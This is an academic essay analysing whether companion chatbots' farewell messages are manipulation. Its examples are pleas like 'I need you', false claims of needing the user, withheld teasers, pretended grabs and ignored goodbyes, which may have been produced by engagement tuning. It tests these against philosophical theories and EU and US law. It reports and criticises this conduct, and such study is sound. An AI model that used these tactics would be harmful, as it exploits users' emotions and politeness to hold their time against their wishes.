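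Repeated use doesn't always make a chatbot more insistent. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation, including four weeks of chats between 110 people and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Over those weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set limits or referred them to outside help. Replika consistently asked questions in the conversations that its users had donated. However, the study didn't examine goodbyes, and GPT-4.1 had only minimal instructions, without the persona of a friend or lover that a companion app would add.

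## How each account sorts the chatbot messages

De Freitas and colleagues classed all six farewell tactics as emotional manipulation. In their working description, these messages appeal to a specific emotion just after the user signals that they are leaving, in an attempt to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. This is close to Rudinow's idea of playing on a supposed weakness. A message can fit the description without being false or making it much harder to leave, so it is an open question which philosophical accounts would count each tactic as manipulation.

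The table compares four of them, on the assumption that a person who wanted the user to stay wrote each message and that the message kept the user talking. Whether software can intend anything is a separate problem.

| Tactic | Trickery account | Mistake Account | Disjunctive account | Cluster account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | Usually no: a question asserts nothing, though it may aim at undeserved guilt | Only if she feels undeserved guilt or stays against her own judgement | Weak yes: it makes leaving slightly awkward | Mild: friends say this too |
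| Emotional neglect: "I need you!" | Yes, if the chatbot has no needs | Yes, if she believes the plea or stays against her judgement | Yes: it is false, and it makes leaving unpleasant | Strong: it works on her sympathy for someone else's benefit |
| Emotional pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | Yes, if nobody had asked her anything | Yes, if she wrongly thinks she owes a reply or stays against her judgement | Yes: it presses her to reply | Moderate: it exploits good manners, but openly |
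| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | Only if there is nothing worth hearing | Only if she expects too much or stays against her judgement | Only if the promise is misleading, since leaving costs her nothing she had | Moderate: its timing and purpose count against it |
| Physical or coercive restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | No: nobody believes in the grab | Rarely: few people would stay because of it against their judgement | Doubtful: pretended force adds little real cost | Moderate: unwanted and controlling, but crude |
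| Ignoring the goodbye | No, unless she thinks her goodbye didn't arrive | Only if it wears down her resolve | Yes, if the app keeps doing it | Mild at first, stronger with repetition |

The plea "I need you" comes closest to manipulation on every account, though on the trickery account only if the plea is false.

### "I need you"

The full message in the experiment was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" If the chatbot has no needs, a user who believes it needs her is mistaken, and any guilt she feels about leaving is undeserved. The trickery account covers this message more easily than it covers the same words from a human partner, who might well mean them.

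Some people think AI systems might have needs. If they might, the message less clearly counts as manipulation under the trickery account, but it is still misleading in other ways.

The words are very poor evidence of a need, because Jessie, the companion in the experiment, gave the same line to everyone in that group, whatever they had been talking about. Even if the underlying model had needs, anyone who believed the line would have been right only by luck. Noggle's early standard for beliefs requires only truth and relevance. To cover a lucky true belief, a defender of the trickery account would have to add that beliefs should also rest on decent evidence.

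Besides implying that the chatbot has needs, the message implies more specifically that leaving would harm it. A typical chatbot does no computing for the conversation between messages, so it isn't waiting for the user to return. Even if it benefited from talking, it is hard to see why talking tomorrow would be worse for it than talking tonight.

The message "I exist solely for you" is false for many companion chatbots, whether or not machines have minds. A popular character on PolyBuzz talks to many people, and the company runs it to make money. The claim is a little more defensible for Replika, which gives each user their own companion.

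If the chatbot's need were real and leaving did cause harm, its plea would resemble one from a lonely friend. The plea would then be manipulative under the trickery account only if it aimed to make the user's sympathy excessive. It would still be manipulative under the disjunctive account, because it makes leaving more unpleasant whether or not it is true. This is useful if nobody can settle whether chatbots have needs. But the disjunctive account also makes a manipulator of a lonely friend who truthfully says "I need you tonight", when he may only be telling someone how he feels.

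Role-play complicates this, because an actor who cries "Don't leave me!" doesn't deceive the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions in drama may not be wrong. Someone who has chosen a possessive character for a romantic story may likewise take "I need you" as part of the story. But when she writes "I think I'll log off now", she is usually talking about her real plans, not the story. If the character's reply changes her mind, the story has affected a real decision, which she may not have agreed to when she started it.

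### Being polite to software

Other users don't believe the plea. Suppose Nora knows her companion is software. Dinner is ready, so she types that she has to go, and the companion replies, "You're leaving already?" She would feel rude closing the app without a word, so she writes, "Sorry, dinner! Talk tomorrow," and answers two more messages before she sits down to eat.

People usually end a conversation by exchanging goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes farewells sensitive moments, because wanting to be polite can conflict with wanting to leave. The companion hasn't said goodbye back, so Nora feels the exchange isn't finished.

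A defender of the trickery account could say that Nora's feeling of rudeness is faulty, because nobody can be rude to something that has no feelings and no standing to be offended. It makes no difference that she knows this, just as Janice's guilt about her holiday was undeserved whether or not Janice knew it. This reply seems right if Nora feels that she would be hurting the companion. But perhaps she just dislikes breaking off in the middle of an exchange, as some people dislike stopping a song before the end, and it is hard to say what would be faulty about that.

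She acts akratically, or against her own judgement, if she thinks she should be at the table but keeps typing. Three short messages suggest that she thinks a minute of politeness does no harm, in which case she isn't acting akratically. Half an hour of typing as her dinner goes cold would suggest that she is.

In a brief exchange, her courtesy is most plausibly a harmless habit. Being polite to everything that talks takes less effort than deciding each time whether politeness is due. Cohen's defence of a general readiness to yield applies here too, since such a habit can be good even if it is pointless in a particular case.

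Yet a company can exploit a good habit. If the app delays Nora by two minutes every evening, she loses about twelve hours a year. She might mind that a lot, even though she makes no obvious mistake on any one evening. The Mistake Account could cover this if she fails to notice how the minutes add up. If she has noticed and still finds it easier to be polite, the delay counts as manipulation only under an account that includes pressure or exploitation without a mistake.

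#### What the replies in the experiment show

Among the participants who wrote again and whose replies the researchers read, about two in five were polite and three in four repeated that they wanted to leave. The polite replies show that people are polite to a companion they know is software, even one that has just pretended to grab them, but not why. "Sorry, I really have to go" could express guilt, habit or amusement. Guilt did not account for any of the extra messages in the experiment, which is weak evidence that the politeness came from habit rather than guilt.

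The repeated wish to leave is weak evidence for the Mistake Account, because a second goodbye is usually part of leaving. Someone who says she wants to go but keeps typing may think it best to say goodbye properly first, in which case she isn't acting against her own judgement. And since the goodbyes were scripted, some participants may have had no strong wish to leave.

The experiment can't show whether people acted akratically, because the researchers didn't ask them, before the chatbot replied, when they meant to stop, or ask them afterwards whether they had gone on while thinking that they should stop.

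### Curiosity, pretended force and ignored goodbyes

"Before you go, I want to say one more thing" need not be misleading, since a language model can always produce one more thing to say. But users expect something worth hearing, and that expectation may be false. Everyone in the relevant group of the experiment received this line, whatever they had talked about, so it can't have referred to anything in particular that Jessie had kept back. The trickery account therefore covers the experimental version fairly well.

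Suppose instead that Nora had asked earlier what time a film was showing, and the app found the answer but was designed to hold it back until she said goodbye. Now the promise is true and her curiosity is reasonable. If she thinks the answer is worth another minute, she doesn't act against her judgement either. So neither the trickery account nor the Mistake Account counts the message as manipulation.

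This isn't clearly pressure. If Nora leaves, she is no worse off than she was before the message, apart from her unsatisfied curiosity. If that counted as making her worse off, every film trailer would be a form of pressure. A defender of the disjunctive account could reply that the app owed her the answer as soon as it had one, so withholding the answer left her worse off than she should have been. That reply is plausible for a question she had asked, but less so for a joke or a "selfie" she didn't know existed.

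The message seems wrong because the app could have told her but withheld the information so that her curiosity would keep her there. The cluster account can count this against the message, because the hidden purpose, the timing and the use of her curiosity are all relevant under that account.

The pretended grab of the arm raises the opposite problem. It is completely open, and nobody forms a false belief about being held. It also can't coerce anyone, because the chatbot has no hand and the user can close the app. Leaving is no harder than before, apart from the unpleasantness of reading the line. Yet readers judged this tactic the most harshly, which is a problem for the trickery and disjunctive accounts.

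Readers may have used "manipulative" loosely to mean "controlling". Another explanation, from the cluster account, is that people recognise manipulation partly by its resemblance to typical cases. Some participants discussed the experiment with Jessie on Reddit afterwards, where one called the companion "suddenly possessive and clingy" and another said it reminded them of certain former "friends". They were comparing it with people they had known, which didn't require believing that anyone had really grabbed or needed them.

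Pretended force may also keep people talking by making them angry. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, expecting their outrage to win him support among other voters. He uses their anger, but it is reasonable, so he hasn't given them a faulty emotion. Similarly, someone who types an angry retort to a chatbot adds to the company's message count. A defender of the trickery account could answer that anger at a chatbot is misplaced, since a chatbot can't wrong anyone. But anger at the company might be appropriate.

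Ignoring a goodbye is the closest of the six tactics to nagging, especially if the app does it repeatedly. A single case may just be an error in interpreting the message, but repetition puts pressure on the user, who has to keep saying that she is leaving.

Nora can close the app, but the father of the teenager who wants a phone can't easily get away from his daughter. Giving in was sensible for him because refusing meant 21 more evenings of nagging. A user who keeps typing to make a chatbot stop has chosen a bad way to do it. This supports the Mistake Account, because yielding should rarely be reasonable when leaving is so easy.

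It may still happen with companions that remember. Suppose Nora's companion is always cold towards her the day after she leaves abruptly, and a cold conversation tomorrow would be worse for her than ten more minutes tonight (8 against 5, in invented figures). She knows that the companion is software and correctly predicts what it will do, so she stays. Her position is like Leah's when Tom threatened to sulk, although much less is at stake. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had a similar reason to avoid quarrels with her AI boyfriend, because the quarrels used up her free messages.

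The disjunctive account counts Nora's case as manipulation, and the Mistake Account doesn't. Noggle could argue that wanting any warmth from software is a mistake. But people enjoy the company of characters in novels without believing they exist, and Nora might enjoy a friendly chat in the same way.

### Messages that nobody intended

So far, each message has had an imaginary human author, but the real messages may not have a human author. Most theories of manipulation require the manipulator to have some kind of intention. In *Online manipulation: Charting the field*, Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk (2022) distinguish two versions of this requirement. The general version requires a manipulator to be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific version also requires the manipulator to have a particular intention. Noggle's 1996 definition is of the specific kind, because it requires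 the manipulator to be trying to induce a faulty mental state.

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell how the farewell messages arose. A plea such as "I need you" could get into an app in at least three ways:

- **Someone asks for it.** A developer instructs the companion to discourage users from leaving, or a member of the public designs a possessive character.
- **Tuning selects it.** The company adjusts its model to produce longer conversations, and pleas become more common because people who receive them keep typing.
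- **The model imitates it.** The model has learned from human writing in which lovers beg each other to stay, and it produces similar lines although nobody at the company wanted them.

Nora could receive the same words in every case, but the intentions behind them differ. The developer in the first case intends to keep users from leaving and uses the chatbot as a tool, much as someone might use a letter to guilt-trip its reader. The designer of a possessive character may only have wanted an exciting story. A company that tunes for engagement intends longer conversations but may not know that its companion chatbots send pleading messages. If the model merely imitates, perhaps nobody has any intention about users leaving.

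If software has no intentions, a strict intention requirement means that only people can manipulate Nora. Jongepier and Klenk explain that technology might then make human manipulation more effective without manipulating anyone itself. This view works well for the developer's instruction. But if a plea arose by imitation, the requirement implies that nobody manipulated Nora, even if the plea deceived her completely and kept her up until two in the morning.

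#### Doing without intention

One response is to drop the requirement of intention. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson develop an "intention-free" view in "Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's edited collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Their short Cardiff University blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, describes a difficulty for views of this kind. In its example, another person's influence floods Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the person hasn't manipulated him. So an intention-free view must require something more than an influence that bypasses reason.

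One possible solution is to ask why the influence is there. If a company's tuning favours pleas because they prolong conversations, the pleas are there because of their effect on users. A stranger whose perfume reminds someone of an old love isn't wearing it because it has that effect. This test would distinguish a tuned chatbot from an accidental influence without assuming the chatbot has a mind. It would not cover a plea that the model merely imitated, unless the company noticed that the plea worked and kept it.

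The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Pepp and her co-authors more cautiously. It lists them among those who could say that manipulation in the full sense requires intention, while machines manipulate in a looser sense. It also cites Sven Nyholm's suggestion that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences. People already talk about deception in this looser way when they say that a moth's colouring deceives birds, without meaning that the moth is lying.

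The looser sense lets us describe what happens to Nora without blaming a machine for it. But we still have to decide which influences are enough like manipulation to count, which brings back the disagreement in the table. A truthful "one more thing" message doesn't count if the influence has to resemble trickery, but it might if the influence has to resemble pressure or a cluster of features.

#### Looking at the user instead

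Another approach separates manipulating someone from being manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) argues that people can be manipulated by technology whatever its capacities. He asks readers to imagine that Iago was a robot all along. Othello would have the same unwarranted suspicions for the same reasons, and they would still be manipulated suspicions.

Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. The injustice can be small. Lying to Othello wronged him, and that wrong explains what he came to believe. If a user stays because of a chatbot's false "I need you", someone has plausibly violated her claim to the truth too.

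The other tactics are harder to fit. To say that the app manipulates Nora when it ignores her goodbye, Klenk would have to explain what the company owed her. Perhaps it owed her an app that lets her go when she asks. That seems reasonable, but Klenk would have to defend it separately, just as Gibert needed to find a right that the nagging teenager infringes. The proposal helps with machines that have no intentions, but it makes what counts as manipulation depend on what users can fairly demand.

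### Klenk's carelessness account

Klenk also has a theory of manipulation, which he developed partly because he thinks the trickery account misses pressure. In one of his examples, Mark is a terrible cook who takes rejection badly. He tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Mark only wants her to eat, and isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unfitting emotion. In another example, Taylor hates drinking but joins in because he needs his cheap room in a fraternity house. Again, it is hard to find anyone trying to make his beliefs, desires or emotions faulty.

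Klenk makes the same point about influence for the target's own good. A school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it wants them to eat better. If they choose for poor reasons, that is a side effect. Klenk concludes that theorists have focused too much on what manipulators try to do, when what matters is what they fail to do.

A defender of the trickery account could answer that people often intend the means they use. If a father knows that his remarks work by making his daughter feel undeserved guilt, he arguably intends the guilt as well as the cancelled holiday. This answer covers many guilt trips, but it doesn't cover Mark's case if he means what he says, because Carola's fear for him is then entirely reasonable.

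In his 2021 article on online manipulation, Klenk defines manipulative action by two conditions:

1. The influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by using some method.
2. The influencer disregards whether the method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk compares manipulators with bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. Manipulators may give good reasons if these happen to work, but they would have used something else if it had worked better. Mark would presumably have praised his own cooking if that had been enough to make Carola eat.

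Klenk's account works best on the message that caused the other accounts trouble. If the app's purpose had been to show Nora why she might want to stay, it would have told her when the film was showing. It used "one more thing" because people stay longer when they are still waiting for an answer. Klenk can call this manipulation even though the promise was true and Nora acted on her own judgement.

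#### Can software be careless?

In a paper on social media and digital well-being, Klenk argues that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate users because the algorithms do not intend their means of influence to reveal the users' reasons. A thunderstorm that keeps Nora indoors doesn't intend this either, but the first condition rules it out as a manipulator because it has no aim. For an algorithm to meet that condition, "aim" must include whatever a system has been set up to achieve.

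That is a fairly natural way to describe a companion tuned for long conversations. It is less natural for one that only imitates clingy lovers, because nothing in that system need favour longer conversations. The carelessness account requires less of a machine than Noggle's early definition does, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem of intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related possibility, that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. A company that rewards long conversations and never checks how its companions respond to a goodbye seems careless in the ordinary sense, even if the pleas came from imitation and nobody wanted them. But the definition is circular if "manipulative ways" just means "careless ways", so we would still need another account to identify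 which replies the designer should have prevented.

#### Testing the account on an open plea

Suppose a companion chatbot tuned for engagement answers a goodbye with "Please stay a little longer." By Klenk's two conditions, this plea is manipulation even though it makes no claim about needs and contains no threat. It became common because it works, and it would have become common whether or not it revealed any reason to stay.

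This is the right result if the app repeats the plea every time Nora tries to leave. It seems harsh if the app asks once and then says goodbye, since a simple request is at the mildest end of Feinberg's scale. Klenk thinks an influence either is manipulation or isn't, so he can't say one plea is less manipulative than ten, but he can say it is less wrong because he allows the moral assessment to depend on context.

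A friendly farewell causes a similar problem. A company might discover that users who receive "Goodbye and take care" are more likely to return the next day, and choose the message for that reason alone. It would then aim to influence users without caring whether the message revealed reasons to them, so the farewell would count as manipulation even though it lets them go at once. Klenk can accept this, since he thinks lovers and parents often manipulate one another harmlessly. But then the word "manipulation" does little to distinguish the app that wishes Nora a peaceful day from the one that begs her to stay.

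The account also has trouble with sincere threats, which it is supposed to handle well. Klenk says coercers differ from manipulators because a coercive threat works by giving the victim a good reason to comply. Mark's threat seems to work the same way. Carola eats because she sees that eating will stop him from hurting himself, and Mark relies on her seeing it. The companion that will be cold tomorrow also gives Nora a real reason to stay, and a tuned system might keep that behaviour only because users understand the consequence.

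Klenk could reply that Mark cares about Carola's reasons only as a means to getting what he wants. But Klenk says much the same about coercers, who do not value reasonable change for its own sake. So if relying on the target's reasons is enough to make someone a coercer, Mark coerces Carola and is no longer an example of manipulation. If it isn't enough, carelessness doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion, and Klenk needs something else that does, such as the strength of the threat.

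### What a test for false statements would miss

The account someone accepts affects what they would look for when checking a companion app. A reviewer who thinks trickery is the whole problem and looks only for false statements would object to "I need you" if she was confident that the chatbot had no needs. She would also object to "I didn't even get an answer!" if the chatbot had asked nothing.

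But "You're leaving already?" is a question, so it can't be false. A true promise of one more thing would pass her test, and when the chatbot ignores a goodbye, there may be no statement to check. She might note that "No, you're not going" is false, but it misleads nobody, so its falsity would hardly explain what is wrong with it. Her test would therefore miss premature exit, the most common tactic in the audit, and could miss the tactic that kept people talking longest.

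The full trickery account is broader than this test because it also covers undeserved guilt and misdirected attention. The reviewer can't identify these from the message alone, since "You're leaving already?" might make one user feel guilty and another smile. She would need to know how users react and, on Noggle's early view, what the influencer thought users ought to feel.

A reviewer who agrees that pressure can be manipulation can use a simpler check and see whether the companion accepts a clear goodbye. This would flag all six tactics, regardless of who or what produced them or whether chatbots have needs. It would also flag "Before you go, you asked me to remind you about your tablets," so the reviewer would still have to judge whether a reply delays the user for her own sake or to keep her on the app.

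## Rules that separate misleading from pressing

A reviewer looking for both trickery and pressure can already draw on European consumer law. *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, bans unfair ways of selling to consumers. Article 5 singles out misleading and aggressive practices, and later articles define each separately. The result looks much like the kind of either/or definition Rudinow proposed for manipulation, though lawmakers were defining unfairness. The directive applies only to traders dealing with consumers, so it doesn't cover Mike, Tom or Ben's friends.

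### Misleading and aggressive practices

Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information. It can also be misleading when every statement in it is true, if their presentation would probably deceive an average consumer. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's nature, its price or the trader's motives. Under Article 7, a practice can also mislead by omitting information that consumers need, including the fact that a message has a commercial purpose. Under both articles, the practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

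Article 8 covers harassment, coercion and undue influence. These make a practice aggressive if they are likely to impair the average consumer's "freedom of choice or conduct" significantly and so change the decision. Article 9 lists what courts must consider:

- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- the trader's use of a misfortune or circumstance that he knows about and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement
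- onerous barriers for consumers who want to end a contract or switch to another trader
- threats to do something that the trader cannot legally do.

Persistence makes nagging work, and the beggar in the chocolate shop relied on timing. The third factor resembles Rudinow's clause about playing on a weakness, except that the misfortune must be real and not just supposed.

Misleading and aggressive practices therefore both change what the consumer decides, but the decision need not be a mistake. If a phone company, rather than his daughter, had pestered the father who faced 21 more evenings of nagging, he would have bought the phone only because of the pestering, and it wouldn't matter that buying it was sensible by then. The verdict also wouldn't reverse between the sixteenth evening and the seventeenth, as it does on Noggle's Mistake Account. And because the test concerns the average consumer,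 a court wouldn't have to find out how this father reasoned.

Undue influence fits this pattern less well. Article 2 defines it as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that "significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor is under pressure from someone with power over him, but he may be fully informed. Read literally, the definition requires the pressure to damage the target's decision-making, so it is closer to Noggle's view. The Directive does not define harassment or coercion, so neither has that restriction.

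The Directive also avoids the question of intention, which troubled most philosophical accounts of chatbots. Under Article 11, courts can stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence, so a company could not defend its chatbot's pleas by showing that the model had merely learned them from romantic fiction.

### What the blacklist bans

An annex to the Directive lists 31 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove that a practice on the list changed a decision. The first 23 are classed as misleading and the other eight as aggressive. Four of the aggressive practices closely resemble tactics from private life.

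| Item | What it bans | Closest tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Visiting consumers at home and ignoring a request to leave or not to return | Nagging in person |
| 26 | "Persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, e-mail or other remote media | Nagging from a distance |
| 28 | Advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it | Getting a child to nag |
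| 30 | Explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy | A guilt trip |

Items 25 and 26 make exceptions for enforcing a contract, so a creditor may be more persistent than a salesman. Under item 28, the phone company may not tell the teenager to nag her father for a phone, though she is free to do so on her own.

Item 30 is the most useful for comparing trickery with pressure, because it bans telling a customer that the trader's job depends on the sale, even when that is true. Item 15, on the misleading list, bans a trader from claiming that he is about to close down "when he is not", so a shopkeeper who really is about to close down may say so.

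The pressure account explains this easily, since the saleswoman makes it more unpleasant to refuse. A defender of the trickery account could say that her job has no bearing on whether the product is worth buying, so she is distracting the customer, as Jack distracted Jill. That is less convincing if the customer cares what happens to the saleswoman. Many people buy from a struggling local bookshop because they care what happens to it, and they don't seem confused. Lawmakers may also have wanted to spare courts from having to find out whether each saleswoman's job was really at risk.

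Some of the aggressive practices involve trickery. Item 24 bans creating the impression that consumers cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract, and item 31 bans creating the false impression that they have won a prize. A customer who wrongly thinks she can't leave is both deceived and under pressure. The reason for classing a lie about a prize as aggressive is less clear.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

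On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist. It is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. If they adopt it unchanged, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

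Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Since the article mentions manipulation as well as deception, its drafters presumably thought the two were different. A new section of the blacklist would add specific designs. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report on a leaked draft, gives ten of them. About half mislead people, for example by hiding prices or making up claims about a product's popularity. Others put pressure on them:

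- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up
- repeating warnings about low stock during checkout
- presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice
- constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made.

The third is a small guilt trip, as when the button for declining a discount reads "No thanks, I prefer to waste money". The last is nagging. Unlike the 2005 list, this one puts tricks and pressure under a single heading. The published proposal keeps the ban on nagging. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions would be prohibited outright.

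When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, a plea to stay is an attempt to reverse her decision to leave, but it is less obvious that this decision is commercial. The 2005 Directive defines a "transactional decision" as a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or exercising a contractual right. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service also counts. A company could then no longer argue that ten more minutes of free chat involved no transaction. But one plea followed by a polite goodbye might still not count as a repeated attempt.

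The proposal is less strict about addictive features. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to give users an option to turn them off. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, worries that companies will cite the option to defend manipulation.

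An off switch works better against some kinds of influence than others. Suppose Nora tends to stay up talking to her companion against her better judgement. She could switch off its pleas in the morning, when she feels little pull from the evening's conversation, much as the father's preference for refusing was clear a week ahead. The switch would help less if she believed the companion needed her, because she would think using it was unkind.

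In September 2026 the Commission also proposed stricter rules for children in the EU KIDS Act. Companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", as Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Because the test concerns the effect on the child, it could cover an honest and undemanding companion as well as a pleading one. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may take a long time to appear.

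### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Three further conditions limit the ban:

1. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
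2. It must cause them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. It must do so in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the article targets AI practices that subtly manipulate people without their noticing. On that reading, the article is close to Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation must be hidden. But recital 29 in the Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of and still cannot control or resist, so pressure is not exempt just because it is open.

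The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, along with manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban can apply even where nobody meant to manipulate. This is because an effect is enough to meet the first condition.

The same condition excludes much pressure, because the AI Act's test covers only informed decisions, whereas the Directive's test for aggressive practices covers freedom of choice. Nora may know that her companion app will be cold tomorrow if she leaves abruptly tonight, and sensibly stay for ten more minutes. The app has changed her decision without making it less informed. Even if she stays against her own judgement, she may still be fully informed. Recital 29 would cover her case only if she could not resist, but someone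 who acts from weakness of will could have done otherwise.

The requirement of significant harm excludes even more. Losing two minutes every evening is annoying but hard to call significant harm. The case is stronger against a companion chatbot that gradually persuades someone to give up her friends, or one that threatens to kill itself if she leaves. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness by itself is not on that list, although it is probably the weakness a companion chatbot can most easily exploit.

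*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) is a report for BEUC, the European consumer organisation, based partly on tests of Replika, Character.ai and Snapchat's My AI. It found that the AI Act and the 2005 Directive were promising but of limited practical use against companion designs that cause dependency.

### State laws in the United States

The first American state laws on companion chatbots dealt mainly with disclosure and self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

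California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break. The law requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

Neither law forbids a chatbot from pleading with an adult who wants to leave. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use the chatbots more. This requirement might have covered messages like "before you go, I want to say one more thing", but lawmakers removed it.

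A disclosure rule makes most sense if the problem is that people mistake a chatbot for a human. The participants who chatted with Jessie already knew she was an AI, and all five manipulative farewells still kept them talking longer. A reminder every three hours also does little about a message that arrives just as someone is trying to leave. The reminder may still help by interrupting a long session and giving the user a chance to reconsider.

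Washington's House Bill 2225, from 2026, addresses farewells directly, but only for minors. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. This description closely fits the emotional neglect tactic but poorly fits the fear of missing out tactic, because a chatbot that offers a selfie does not pretend to be upset.

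The Washington rule also does not require a general theory of manipulation. A reviewer needs to know only what the chatbot did and when. But companies can switch to a tactic not on the list, and the most effective message in the experiment would be an obvious choice.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed something broader, a right not to be manipulated. In *Manipulation* (2025), he treats manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He thinks the law should not enforce the whole moral right straight away, because a general ban could be vague and cover too much. He would begin with particular practices, especially those that trick people out of time or money, which he compares to theft.

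The comparison with theft fits a subscription with hidden renewal terms. It could also fit a chatbot's false "I need you", since the user gives up time she would have kept if she had known the truth. It fits open pressure less well. The father who buys a phone to stop the nagging knows exactly what he is paying for, so if his daughter has taken something from him, she has done it openly, more like a robber than a pickpocket.

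Social pressure is also hard to fit under a definition based on trickery. Ben's friends truthfully let him know that they will think less of him if he refuses the cigarette. This may be unkind, but it gives him a relevant fact to consider. They would be tricking him if they pretended that everyone at school smoked.

In earlier work, Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. That definition covers more kinds of pressure. Neither the friends who keep holding out the packet to Ben nor a teenager who asks for the fortieth time is trying to prompt reflection. But the definition also covers much harmless influence, such as cheerful music in a shop, so a legal right based on it would need many exceptions. A right based on the narrower definition is easier to enforce but does not cover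 most nagging or honest emotional blackmail.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In addition to the laws that apply to companies, AI developers write rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should act and why, contains two tests for manipulation. Under the first, it is a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Under the second, Claude should not use persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases".

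The disclosure test detects trickery well because a trick usually fails once the target knows about it. A companion chatbot could hardly tell a user, "I am pretending to need you so that you will keep typing." Open pressure, however, often still works when disclosed. The nagging teenager would happily explain that she will keep asking until she gets a phone, and saying so might even help her. A chatbot could likewise disclose its method completely by announcing that it would repeat its request until the user gave in.

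The ban on exploiting weaknesses can cover such cases. If a chatbot pleads because soft-hearted users find it hard to leave, it exploits a weakness whether or not they notice. But this test has the same problem as Rudinow's definition, since it is unclear whether an ordinary dislike of being pestered is a psychological weakness. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by also saying that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is engaging. Such a person might say "Leaving already?" once, but wouldn't say it every night to keep a friend from going to dinner.

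The constitution also forbids companies that build on Claude from making it manipulate users against their own interests, though they may give it a persona. Its examples of such manipulation include threats as well as false urgency. Threats can be sincere and open, so the rule explicitly covers some pressure that involves no deception.

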